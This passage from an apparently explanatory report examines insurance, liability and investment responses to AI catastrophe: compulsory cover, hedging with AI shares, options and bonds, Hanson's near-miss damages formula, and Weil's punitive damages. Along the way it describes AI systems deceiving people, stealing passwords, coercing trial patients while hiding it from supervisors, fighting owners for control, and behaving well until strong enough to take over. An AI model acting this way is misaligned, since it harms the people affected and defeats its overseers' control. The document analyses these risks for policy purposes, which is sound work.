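Trout would instead require only the few companies at the frontier to insure against a short list of catastrophes, for at least about $2 billion each. They could not use their own captive insurers. After talking to insurers, Trout thinks a few of them might sell several hundred million dollars of such cover for an annual premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but that the market would probably fail much beyond $500 million. Trout would therefore have lawmakers encourage the developers to form a mutual. If the developers refused, the government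 could force insurers to set up a joint pool, which would charge more.

But $2 billion is only about 1.5% of the money Anthropic has on hand, so the company already has good reason to avoid a loss of that size. It is judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages it owes) only for losses in the hundreds of billions, and nobody would sell it that much insurance. The usual argument for compulsory insurance is therefore weakest at the amount of coverage Trout proposes, except for developers with much less money.

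Trout also makes arguments that don't depend on developers being unable to pay. The company that builds the most powerful model first may well be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overvalued the prize. An insurer with $2 billion at stake would employ specialists to think about disasters and would not share the founders' optimism. These arguments are plausible but mostly theoretical, and Trout acknowledges that they need more testing.

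### When insurers police their customers

Trout calls it "regulation by insurance" when insurers prevent more harm than their cover causes by encouraging carelessness. This can happen only if companies would otherwise take too little care. It is more likely when the insurer specialises in the risk or is a mutual, has a few large customers, and could go bankrupt from a single loss. Clear liability law also helps.

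Car insurers have had some of the clearest successes. American insurers paid for crash tests long before the government ran its own, and lobbied for compulsory airbags. A study that Trout cites found that drivers who let their insurer monitor them became about 30% safer. But insurance can also make drivers less careful. Another study found that car insurance and limits on drivers' liability led to more traffic deaths.

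Pollution insurance also has a mixed record. It appears to have reduced the risk of large accidents, such as oil spills and leaks from underground tanks, but some research suggests that it made companies less careful about small, frequent pollution. This supports Trout's view that insurers try hardest when one accident could hurt them badly.

In the worst cases, insurers reduced lawsuits without reducing harm. Insurers that covered employers against discrimination claims mostly taught them how to avoid being sued. Some cyber insurers brought in lawyers who kept damaging findings about security failures secret, which protected the customer but stopped others from learning from its mistakes. Strict liability would make such secrecy less tempting, because hiding evidence of carelessness does little for a company that has to pay anyway.

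Frontier developers meet some of Trout's conditions. They are few and large, and one accident could ruin their insurer. But AI changes quickly, the law is unsettled, and insurers have struggled to reduce losses from crime. Insurers would know little about how to stop a terrorist from misusing a model, though they could require the developer to test its safeguards.

Competition may also discourage insurers from policing their customers. If an insurer spends $10 million on making a developer safer, a rival can offer the developer a lower price the next year because the developer is now less risky. The first insurer then loses both the customer and the $10 million. Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, who have written about the limits of regulation by insurance, consider this a serious obstacle. Insurers competing on price may also fail to enforce their own requirements, as cyber insurers did.

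Trout's answer is to have only one insurer. American Nuclear Insurers is the only seller of the liability cover that nuclear operators must buy, and research on Swiss housing insurance suggests that monopolies spend more on preventing losses. A monopoly could overcharge, but a mutual would have no reason to, since it would return any surplus to its members.

A single insurer covering every developer could still discourage better safeguards if developers were liable only for negligence. Courts often judge negligence by comparing a company with the rest of its industry. If one developer adopted a better safeguard, the others might look careless without it, and the insurer could face more claims. It might therefore prefer that nobody adopt the safeguard. Under strict liability, the insurer would pay for accidents whether or not the developer was careless, so it would have more reason to want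 every developer to use the safeguard.

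## How investors could hedge against advanced AI

An industry mutual or a government backstop would pay people harmed by an AI system. Neither would pay a worker who lost a job to AI or a saver whose pension fund fell by a third, because nobody would be liable for those losses. These people can protect themselves only through the assets they own, and an investment that offsets one kind of loss may make another worse.

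### What a payout is worth

Suppose two contracts each have a 10% chance of paying $1,000, so each pays $100 on average. One pays if its owner's spending power halves, and the other pays if it doubles. Economists often assume that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of what a person can spend. An extra dollar is then worth four times as much as usual if spending power halves and a quarter as much if it doubles, so the first contract is worth $400 to its owner and the second $25.

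In general, an investment's value is the sum, over every possible outcome, of

probability × value of a dollar in that outcome × payout in that outcome.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, point out that a dollar could become worthless either because everybody is dead or because everybody already has all they want. A payout in either case, however large, adds nothing to a hedge's value to an investor.

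### Six investments and five outcomes

The table applies this rule to the four sizes of AI loss and to a benign boom, in which AI raises both output and wages without a disaster. An economy-wide loss could be a crash in share prices, or a fall in wages while AI companies prosper, and many investments would do well in only one of these. According to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks tank as AI sell-off deepens ahead of Nvidia earnings* (2026), the Federal Reserve's staff are modelling similar scenarios: a productivity boom, rising unemployment, and a disappointing payoff that lowers share prices.

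| | Faulty update, $20 billion | Engineered pandemic, $1.6 trillion | Economy-wide loss | Extinction | Benign boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of an extra dollar | Normal for most people | High | High | Zero | Low |
| AI shares | Fall | Fall | Fall in a crash; probably rise if only wages fall | Nothing | Probably rise |
| Index put options | Pay little or nothing | Pay | Pay in a crash; nothing if only wages fall | Nothing | Nothing |
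| Reinsurers' shares | Fall, then may recover | Fall sharply | Fall in a crash; little change if only wages fall | Nothing | Uncertain |
| Catastrophe bonds | Mostly keep paying | Mostly keep paying | Mostly keep paying | Nothing | Keep paying |
| Bets on higher interest rates | Little change | Probably lose | Probably lose in a crash; uncertain if only wages fall | Gain beforehand, if at all | Probably gain |
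| Cash | Keeps its value | Keeps its value, barring inflation | Keeps its value, barring inflation | Nothing | Keeps its value but misses the gains |

**AI shares** would fall after a faulty update because customers and regulators would become warier, and they would fall further if an AI model had helped to cause a pandemic. They would probably rise in a boom, but *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives several reasons they might not. The most successful company might not be listed on a stock exchange, a government might take it over, or it might have promised to give away its largest profits. A boom could also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth $74 today at a 3% interest rate but only $39 at 10%, so if rates rose that much, expected profits would have to almost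 double to keep the share price the same.

An index put option pays the amount by which a share index ends below an agreed level. A $20 billion loss is too small to move the whole market much. On 5 November 2026, worries about data centre construction and the returns on AI spending put the Nasdaq 100 on course to lose more than $2 trillion, over 100 times as much, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026). A put would pay after a large enough crash, but it would not help a worker whose wages fell while share prices rose.

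Someone who buys **catastrophe bonds** takes on an insurer's risk, so the bonds don't themselves provide protection. They are attractive because losses on most of them depend on storms and earthquakes, which AI doesn't affect. The few cyber and mortality bonds are exceptions. A bond that covered AI catastrophes would be an especially bad choice for someone who feared them, because it would lose value just when its owner needed the money.

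An investor can bet on higher interest rates by shorting long-term government bonds, whose prices fall when rates rise. This bet would probably lose in a crisis, when people usually rush to buy these bonds and push rates down. Cash gains nothing in a disaster, but it is the only investment in the table that doesn't require predicting which disaster will happen.

### AI shares as protection against lost wages

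*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models how much people might pay for AI shares to protect themselves against losing income to AI. In the model, there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden jump in what AI can produce. When it happens, the economy grows, but ordinary households end up poorer because most of the gain goes to founders and early investors, whose private shares the public can't buy. Listed AI shares are the closest thing to a hedge that households can get, so households bid up the price.

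The model expresses that price as a price-dividend ratio, which is the share price divided by the yearly dividend. The ratio is A / (1 − A), where

A = β(1 + g)^(1−γ) × [(1 − p) + p(1 − ξ) × (φ(1 + η))^(−γ) × Γ].

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| β | Weight on next year's wellbeing compared with this year's | 0.96 |
| g | Growth in an ordinary year | 2% |
| γ | Risk aversion: how quickly a dollar loses value as people get richer | 4 |
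| p | Yearly chance of a singularity | 1% |
| ξ | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | 0 |
| φ | Fraction of its share of total consumption that the household keeps | 0.5 |
| η | Rise in total consumption | 50% |
| Γ | Factor by which the company's dividend grows | 3.2 for AI shares, 1.2 for others |

The first term in the square brackets covers ordinary years. The second covers a singularity that people survive, and is the product of a probability, the value of a dollar and a payout. In that scenario, total consumption rises by half but the household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. With a risk aversion of 4, a dollar is then worth 0.75^(−4), or about 3.2 times its usual value. AI dividends also more than triple in that scenario.

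The formula gives a ratio of 13.3 for shares in other companies. It would give about 76 for AI shares, because it assumes that each later singularity would raise their dividends as much as the first. That can't happen, since the first one already raises AI companies' share of all dividends from 15% to 32%. A numerical solution that allows for this gives 26.5, about twice the ratio for other shares. If a fifth of singularities caused extinction, the ratios would be 20.5 for AI shares and 12.0 for other shares. The gap narrows because the extra dividends from AI shares are valuable only if people survive to receive them.

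Hedging lost wages with AI shares takes a lot of money. Suppose a worker earning $60,000 a year would lose a quarter of that, or $15,000 a year, and wanted growth in AI dividends to replace it. On the model's figures, the worker would need about $180,000 of AI shares, three times a year's pay, or about $1 million of other companies' shares. Few workers have either sum, and those with the least savings may be the most likely to need the hedge.

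For them, the paper considers government transfers instead. In its example, a larger singularity multiplies output tenfold but leaves ordinary households with half their old consumption. A 30% tax on AI owners would raise their consumption to 3.5 times its old level, even if the government wasted more than a quarter of the money. This result depends on the tenfold growth, and the same policy helps much less in the smaller singularity.

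AI agents wrote most of this paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them an outline and a set of tests, then corrected some errors by hand. Chen writes in the preface that Proposition 3, about whether it would make sense for people who can't hedge to block AI development, is incorrect as written. It holds only if extinction risk is left out. The share prices above don't depend on it. The paper credits its main idea to Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, who argued in 2012 that innovation harms existing workers and investors, who can't buy shares in the future companies that will displace them. They also argued that investors accept lower returns on growth shares because these shares partly hedge that risk.

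It is hard to tell whether real investors think this way. Chen notes that the technology-heavy Nasdaq index has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but it would have done the same if investors simply expected higher profits. Anthropic listed in November 2026, so ordinary investors can now buy shares in at least one frontier developer. That should make the hedge somewhat better, though *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026) reports that the shares fell almost immediately.

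### Why AI might raise interest rates

Chow and colleagues argue that real interest rates (rates after inflation) should rise if investors expect either a transformed economy or human extinction. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in ten years, and even less if they expect to die. When fewer people want to lend, borrowers have to pay higher rates.

The simplest version is an equation called the Ramsey rule:

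r = ρ + g/σ.

Here r is the real interest rate, g is consumption growth, and σ measures how willing people are to move spending from one year to another. ρ measures impatience, including the chance of not being alive to spend the money. If σ is 1 and ρ is 1%, growth of 1% gives a real interest rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. A 5% yearly chance of extinction would add about five percentage points to either rate.

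Chow and colleagues draw their evidence mainly from inflation-linked bonds and from surveys of forecasters in 89 countries. When forecasters raised their estimate of growth over the next ten years by one percentage point, real interest rates tended to rise by about half a point. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in rates, so other causes usually matter more. They rely on studies of individuals for the effect of expected death. People in Malawi saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives, and people who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

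Investors who thought the market was wrong could profit from this argument. In an earlier essay, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish observed that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was far off or markets were badly underestimating it.

The argument could fail in several ways. Interest rates depend on how much people value future dollars, so uncertainty can lower rates even when people expect to be richer on average. If the spending power of the owner in the earlier example is equally likely to halve or double, it rises by 25% on average. But the average value of a dollar to the owner also rises, to just over twice its present level, so the owner should save more. Rates could also fall if most of the gains went to a few rich people who save a lot.

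Extra money may also remain just as valuable to people as they get richer. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could keep people eager to spend however rich they become. If AI produced a drug that added 20 healthy years to life, even someone with ten times today's income might want more money. In that case, interest rates would still rise if people expected extinction, but not if they expected abundance.

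### What interest rates have done

Andrews and Farboodi studied how US government bond yields moved around the dates of 30 major model releases by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point on some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the 17 releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected general AI sooner. In one test, falls that large around those releases would have occurred by chance less than 1% of the time. In a second test, which made no assumption about how companies time their releases, the figure was 3%.

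Bond prices tended to rise around the AI releases that most impressed forecasters, which is the opposite of what the simple theory predicts. Investors may have become more pessimistic about their own future spending. Each release may instead have made an extreme outcome seem slightly less likely, by about a tenth of a percentage point a year. Or AI could be moving wealth to people who save more of it and buy bonds. The data can't distinguish between these explanations. In any case, an investor who had sold bonds short to profit from AI progress would have tended to lose money around these releases.

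Over the whole period, though, real rates have risen a lot. The American ten-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.91% on 2 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). In August, the Treasury sold 30-year inflation-linked bonds at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years, according to Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). If each percentage point of expected growth adds half a point to real rates, expected annual growth would have to have risen by 2.6 points to explain the whole increase. That would imply a very strong economy, but growth far below 30%.

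AI could also raise interest rates because its builders need to borrow. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta had sold almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August 2026, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025 (Robertson, *Analysis-AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, 2026). Economists at AMRO, a research body for East and Southeast Asian governments, studied 14 bond announcements by large technology companies. Ten-year real yields rose 0.031 percentage points more on those days than on other days (Newsroom America, *AI Bond Boom Lifts US Treasury Yields, AMRO Analysis Finds*, 2026). If all 14 rises had lasted, they would add up to 0.43 points, a third of the increase in real yields since 2022.

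The economist Robin Brooks argues from data on national saving and investment that the American government's deficit, rather than AI, is pushing up long-term interest rates (Brooks (2026), *Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*). Brooks also tested this when AI shares fell sharply in early November. If AI had been pushing up long-term rates, those rates should have fallen too. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the rate that investors expected for the period ten to twenty years ahead did not (Brooks (2026), *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*).

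One week is not much evidence, and evidence from October points the other way. Yardeni's *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (2026) reports that the ten-year yield fell 0.09 percentage points in a day during an AI scare that month, despite two bad inflation reports. Yields also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. Econbrowser's *Major Shocks, Major Real Interest Rate Increases* (2026) shows that real yields jumped after President Trump's 2025 tariffs and the start of the war with Iran. The rise in rates is therefore very weak evidence about whether investors expect transformative AI.

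The bet would pay well if the theory were right. If real rates rose by one percentage point, the 30-year bond sold in August would lose about 17% of its price, so an investor who had sold $100,000 of it short would gain about $17,000. If real rates reached 10%, the gain would be about $66,000. But in a benign boom the investor would probably already be rich and have little use for the money. The bet makes more sense for someone who expects total output to soar while their own income falls, but the theory's prediction that rates would rise is least certain in that case.

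### Testing a reinsurer's share as a hedge

A reinsurer can gain from a disaster if it still has enough capital afterwards to sell cover at higher prices. But it also owns a large portfolio of investments, and it could lose more on those in an AI-led crash than on any claim.

A hypothetical reinsurer has $10 billion of its owners' capital and another $20 billion set aside for future claims. It invests $3 billion of this money in shares and $27 billion in bonds. If reinsurers paid for all the damage from the faulty update in proportion to their capital, this one would owe $250 million.

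Now suppose AI shares collapse and the whole market falls 40%. The reinsurer loses $1.2 billion on its shares. If half its bonds are corporate bonds and those lose 5%, it loses another $675 million. Together, these losses take almost 19% of its capital, more than seven times what the faulty update cost it, even though it has received hardly any claims. Some claims could follow if shareholders sue company directors over the crash.

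The bond losses are plausible. Reuters reported that the cost of insuring against a default by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, reached a record high in November. Insurers presumably hold some of the many bonds that technology companies have been selling. A reinsurer that held mostly government bonds would be safer, because those might gain value in a crash and offset part of the loss.

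A benign AI boom could also hurt the reinsurer if it raised interest rates. If rates rose by two percentage points, $27 billion of bonds with an average life of four years would lose roughly $2 billion in value. As in 2022, much of that loss would be temporary, and the reinsurer would earn more on new bonds.

The shares would therefore work best after an accident that hit other companies' policyholders and left financial markets calm. A dollar would be worth no more than usual to most people then, so the hedge has little value to them. A business that buys a lot of cyber insurance is an exception. If its $1 million premium rose by 40% after an accident, profits on reinsurers' shares could help pay the extra $400,000.

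### What it costs to wait

Puts are a more direct hedge against a crash, but they expire. Suppose a saver with $100,000 in an index fund spends $1,500 a year (1.5%) on puts that start to pay once the index has fallen 20%. If the index falls 40%, the puts pay $20,000. The saver would have spent only $4,500 if that crash came in the third year, but after 13 years without a crash they would have spent $19,500, almost as much as the puts would pay.

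A market fall can also be painful without being large enough for the saver's puts to pay out. Bomey reports that between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost 47.5% of its value and the Nasdaq lost 17.9%, but the S&P 500 lost only 11.6%. The saver's puts would have paid nothing if they had expired on 20 November. A put on Nvidia alone would have paid a lot, but such puts cost far more.

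Waiting for a warning doesn't solve the problem, because puts cost more when investors are afraid. On 16 November, the VIX, an index of the volatility that option prices imply, jumped by as much as 25% to 24.52, Xinhua reported. By a standard pricing formula, a one-year put like the saver's costs about 0.7% of the portfolio when expected volatility is 20% and 1.5% when it is 25%, so anyone who bought after the jump could have paid twice as much.

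The seller must also be able to pay. On an exchange, a clearing house guarantees each option and collects collateral from sellers as prices move. A private contract tied to a particular AI disaster would depend on one company's ability to pay. If the contract promises $1 million and the seller has a 40% chance of defaulting in that disaster, the average payout is $600,000, even if the seller is very unlikely to fail in a normal year. The insurer AIG sold a lot of protection against mortgage losses before 2008 and needed a government rescue when those losses arrived. A bank or fund with large holdings of AI shares would be a similarly poor choice to sell protection against an AI crash.

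### Should people who fear AI bet against the market?

Some economists have challenged people who warn of AI catastrophe to sell the market short. They argue that someone who truly expects disaster should expect share prices to fall and can profit from knowing it first, so refusing to bet suggests that the belief isn't very firm. Extinction would make the winnings useless, but many AI disasters would leave survivors who badly needed money. For people already exposed to a crash, selling short would hedge their losses.

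The strongest objection to shorting AI companies is that danger and share prices could rise together. AI companies may be at their most profitable just before they lose control of their systems. A short seller would then lose money every year until the disaster and, if it was sudden enough, would never collect. Even someone who correctly predicts a crash can lose money by selling short too early. If a share doubles and then falls 47.5%, it ends 5% above where it started, so anyone who shorted it at the start has still made a loss. Many short sellers would have run out of collateral by the time the price peaked.

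Whether the saver's puts are worth buying depends on what kind of AI disaster occurs, as well as how likely one is. Suppose the saver thinks there is a 20% chance of an AI disaster within ten years, that half of such disasters would kill everyone, and that half of the rest would leave share prices high. That leaves a 5% chance of a disaster in which the puts pay $20,000, or $1,000 on average. Even if a dollar were worth four times as much then, the benefit would be $4,000, against a cost of $15,000 over the ten years. Fear of AI alone would justify the puts only if the chance of a survivable AI crash were at least about 19%, though the saver might have other reasons to buy them, since they would also pay in ordinary crashes.

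An investor who fears AI can sensibly decline to short the market, but it is hard to justify keeping all their savings in AI shares while expecting a crash that people survive. Selling some of those shares reduces the risk and costs nothing each year beyond the returns they give up. Shares in companies that have little to do with AI may also fall less. When the S&P 500 fell 1.92% on 16 November, shares in utilities and in makers of everyday goods rose slightly. Buying puts as well makes the most sense for people such as an AI company's employees, who could lose their job and their savings in the same month.

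### Should philanthropists hold AI shares to pay for safety work?

Unlike a saver, a charity that funds AI safety research may need the most money if AI advances quickly, whether or not the economy does well. Some philanthropists therefore consider "mission hedging", or owning assets that gain value as the problem they work on gets worse.

Suppose a foundation has $100 million, and AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. If the foundation bought AI shares, it would end up with $200 million in the fast case and $40 million in the slow one. A diversified portfolio would be worth $120 million either way, so the two investments have the same average return. If a dollar of safety research does twice as much good in the fast case, the foundation would do 22% more good on average by holding AI shares. But if progress is so fast that new researchers have no time to achieve anything, and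 a dollar does only half as much good as in the slow case, it would do 22% less good by holding them.

Supporters of mission hedging think the first case is more realistic, because there is more to fix and others have less time to fix it. Critics reply that research takes years, so money that arrives during a rapid advance is too late, and the foundation should spend more now. Financial analysis can't settle this disagreement, because it is about how safety research works.

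The hedge also assumes that AI shares follow AI progress, but the link looks weak. Andrews and Farboodi found that Nvidia's share price showed little unusual movement around model releases, including those that made forecasters expect general AI sooner. The link may be closer over several years. But when AI shares dropped on 5 November, Reuters attributed much of the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre building. The drop would have forced a foundation that relied on those shares to cut its grants.

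Owning AI shares creates a conflict of interest too. A foundation whose endowment would fall if governments restricted AI has a financial reason to oppose restrictions, or at least to fund people who don't propose them. Even if its staff ignored this incentive, outsiders might not believe that they had. Defenders of owning the shares answer that the extra money could outweigh the harm, and that buying existing shares from another investor gives an AI company little new capital.

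Many donors to AI safety made their money in AI companies, so they already own far more AI shares than they would buy as a hedge. They have a stronger case for selling, because a crash in those shares would shrink their giving in a single year, and research groups that depended on them would have to dismiss staff even if AI systems kept improving. Donors without such holdings have a better case for buying a modest amount of AI shares, if they believe safety research will still have time to work when AI is advancing fastest.

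## Losses that leave no one to pay

An investment that pays out after human extinction is worthless to its owner. An insurance policy against causing extinction would be equally useless as a way of making an AI developer careful. The argument has four steps:

1. Liability insurance makes a company more careful only if a riskier company pays a higher premium.
2. Insurers base premiums on the claims they expect to pay, plus the cost of the capital behind them.
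3. After extinction, nobody would be alive to make a claim or pay one.
4. The premium for extinction cover would therefore be close to zero, however dangerous the company was.

Suppose a law made every frontier developer carry $1 trillion of cover against extinction. An insurer could sell it for little more than its administrative costs, because no one would be left to make a claim. A developer that took a 1-in-10 chance of killing everyone would pay the same premium as one that took a 1-in-a-billion chance.

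The developer's own staff would die too, which gives them some reason to be careful, but they would bear only a tiny share of the total loss. Weil, the law professor who co-wrote the proposal for AI catastrophe bonds, gives an example in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). A developer has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, which would make 8 billion lives worth $80 quadrillion and the expected loss $80 billion. Leaving aside what customers gain, the expected loss is larger than the expected profit, but the developer would still profit on average from taking the gamble.

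### When a company can't pay

Extinction is the extreme case of the judgment-proof problem. The legal economist Steven Shavell pointed out that a company that can't pay all the damages it might owe will ignore any liability beyond its assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to start-ups that sell automated legal advice. Such a start-up can serve thousands of people cheaply, so one systematic error could cost its customers far more than the company owns.

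The same holds for much richer companies if the loss is large enough. A developer with $131 billion, about what Anthropic has on hand, would lose all of it in a $200 billion disaster and could lose no more in a $1.6 trillion one, so it has no financial reason to stop the smaller disaster from growing into the larger.

Victims might not get the full $131 billion. In an American bankruptcy, lenders with a claim on particular assets, called secured creditors, are paid before people the company has injured, according to a passage cited in *Tort Law in a World of Scarce Compensatory Resources*. If lenders had secured $50 billion of loans against the developer's data centres, at most $81 billion would be left for the victims.

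In theory, a company with few assets might also be too careful. If a disaster would bankrupt it anyway, its victims can't collect the money it has already spent on safety, so it in effect gets a discount on that spending. Trout agrees with Shavell that this hardly matters for rare disasters. With a 1% chance of ruin, the discount on $100 million of safety spending is worth only $1 million. Studies of environmental damage, by contrast, find strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care.

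The usual remedy is to make the company buy insurance or hold a minimum amount of assets, but private insurance covers far less than the largest possible losses. Weil told AXRP that policies tend to cover at most around $10 billion, enough to pay for about 1,000 deaths at $10 million each. At that value per death, a disaster that killed a million people would cost $10 trillion. Trout estimates that one company could buy at most about $20 billion of coverage, and Trout and colleagues treat losses above $50 billion as nearly uninsurable by private companies.

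Trout no longer thinks the judgment-proof problem is the main reason developers take too little care. The race for market share and founders' overconfidence may matter as much or more. Trout suspects that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI would not act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents. If that is right, making developers able to pay for a disaster would not be enough to make them careful. They would also have to face the cost while they were still deciding what to build.

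### Paying people in advance

Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher who wants a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, calls a payment of this kind "apocalypse insurance". Before taking a risk, developers would pay everyone whose life it endangers. Soares compares this to aircraft, which have a small chance of crashing onto people who never agreed to have them overhead. In principle, airlines could pay those people a small sum for the danger, and would then have a reason to build safer planes.

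In Weil's example, a person who values their life at $10 million would be owed $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death. Paying that to 8 billion people would cost $80 billion, which is more than the developer expects to make, so it would abandon the project or find a safer way to do it.

Critics reply that this isn't insurance, because nobody pools risks or receives anything after a loss. They are right, but that is mainly an objection to the name. A harder objection to answer is that there is no agreed probability for calculating the payment. There is no record of past extinctions to count, and estimates based on other evidence vary widely.

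If the developer needed everyone's consent, one refusal could block the project, and some people would refuse any sum, especially rich people who have little use for more money. A government could set the price instead, but the payment would then be closer to a tax than a trade. The $10 figure also works only for small risks. Someone who accepts $10 for a one-in-a-million chance of death would probably not accept $5 million for a 50% chance.

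A developer might also offer to pay with a share of the wealth it hopes to create. If it expected to keep a tenth of an enormous future fortune, it could promise everyone else a slightly larger share and pay nothing today. But the promise would be worthless if the catastrophe it was meant to cover happened.

The idea works better as a moral argument than as a policy. Soares doesn't expect any country to adopt it, and offers it mainly to show that even a strict believer in free markets should object to what AI companies are doing.

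### Hanson's formula for near misses

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes charging developers for smaller accidents that resemble the beginning of a catastrophe. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system improves itself very quickly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson argues that for every such catastrophe there should be many near misses, as when an AI system tries to hide its plans and fails. A developer that had to pay heavily for near misses would try to prevent them, which would also make the catastrophe less likely.

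Developers would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. The damages would be

D = (M + H) × F^N.

H is the harm to the victims. Lawmakers would choose M, a fixed sum, and F, a multiplier greater than 1. N is how many of these eight conditions contributed to the harm: the AI system was improving itself, it was acting as an agent, it could do a wide range of tasks, it deceived people on purpose, its values had changed greatly, it fought its owners for control, it stole from others, and its owners monitored it negligently.

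Suppose M is $1 million, F is 3, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did $10 million of harm. The models were agents with a wide range of abilities, and they stole passwords, so at least three conditions arguably apply. The damages would be $11 million × 27, or $297 million. If a court also found that OpenAI had monitored the models negligently, the damages would triple to $891 million. If all eight conditions applied, the damages would be about $72 billion.

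Hanson wanted a formula to limit the discretion of judges and juries. Weil told AXRP that the formula wouldn't limit that discretion much, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. In the example, one disputed judgment about monitoring is worth almost $600 million. Weil also finds it arbitrary to give all eight conditions the same weight. An AI system that fights its owners for control is surely more alarming than one that can do a wide range of tasks.

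The scheme's main attraction is that it costs little if Hanson is right to worry less about AI than many do, because nobody pays the extra damages if near misses never happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone, said the rule might help if countries enforced it worldwide. In a separate post also called *Foom Liability*, a supporter proposes requiring the most ambitious AI labs to insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, and prefers this to banning their research.

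### Weil's punitive damages

Weil would tie the extra damages to an estimate of how bad the accident could have been. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it can't find enough willing patients, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred people suffer $100,000 of harm each, or $10 million in all.

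A jury then decides that using this system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims receives $20 million in punitive damages on top of their $100,000. The developer is charged for the risk before any catastrophe happens because nobody could make it pay afterward.

The $2 billion is the right amount only if a system this dangerous is certain to have a near miss. If the chance of a near miss is 10%, the developer expects to pay only $200 million. Weil's full formula seems to allow for this. As *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains, a developer that makes small accidents rarer without reducing the uninsurable risk should expect to pay as much in punitive damages as before, unless it eliminates those accidents completely. At a 10% chance, the award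 for one near miss would have to rise to $20 billion. That is twice the most that Weil says insurance can cover, which means many developers could not pay the penalty either.

American courts would also have to change their rules. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and are reluctant to let them exceed ordinary damages by a large multiple. Here the multiple is 200. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could make the change, and suggests in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that part of the money could go to an AI safety fund. Trout and colleagues note that other scholars want to limit or ban punitive damages, which would make liability easier to insure.

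Trout doubts that the awards would be constitutional and that courts could estimate the risks consistently. Accidents that reveal a larger danger might also be hard to find. Even if they weren't, the awards would give developers only a vague idea of what to fix, and some might decide they were better off investing in lawyers than in safeguards.

Weil answers that juries don't have to be precise. If their estimates are too high about as often as they are too low, a developer will still expect to pay roughly the right amount. A jury also knows more than a regulator who must judge a system before anyone has used it, because the jury has seen how the system failed. Both points are reasonable, but the first assumes many cases, and a developer that faces one such lawsuit in ten years can't count on the errors averaging out.

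More seriously, a catastrophe might come without a near miss, because an AI system clever enough to be a threat might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. Weil accepts that the plan works badly if near misses are rare, and that developers might remove these warnings without removing the danger, for example by training a system not to attempt small deceptions. The formula is meant to counter this by giving the most weight to accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, but a jury would have to work out which accidents those were.

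Weil would also require developers to buy more insurance as their models became more dangerous, and still recommended combining this requirement with punitive damages in a talk listed by Harvard (2026). Insurers would then act as a check on optimistic founders. But an insurer has reason to worry only about losses it might have to pay, so it would care about near misses because of the punitive damages, and about extinction only to the extent that its risk was correlated with the risk of near misses.

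### Trout's fee for each training run

Instead of relying on the courts, Trout would require developers to pay the government a fee before each training run that uses more than a set amount of computing power. In return, the government would cover their liability for uninsurable disasters. This cover would be meaningless for extinction, since the government couldn't pay either, so that part of the fee would really be a tax on the danger.

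A government agency would estimate how much damage each kind of disaster would do. To estimate the probabilities, it would survey experts every year or so, including the developers' own, who may know things that outsiders don't. It can't check the answers against events, so it would score them with the Bayesian Truth Serum, a method the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004.

Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose the survey asks whether a model of a certain size has more than a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. If 40% say yes but the experts had predicted 25%, those who said yes earn a bonus. Those who said no are penalized, because 60% gave that answer and the experts had predicted 75%.

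This rewards honesty because people tend to think their own opinion is more common than others think it is. An expert who privately believes the risk is high will therefore expect "yes" to be the surprisingly common answer. But this holds only if the expert thinks most of the others are also being honest.

Developers would have a reason to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests outnumbering them with independent experts, fining collusion, and ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee. But a developer whose answers don't affect its own fee could exaggerate the risk to raise its rivals' fees.

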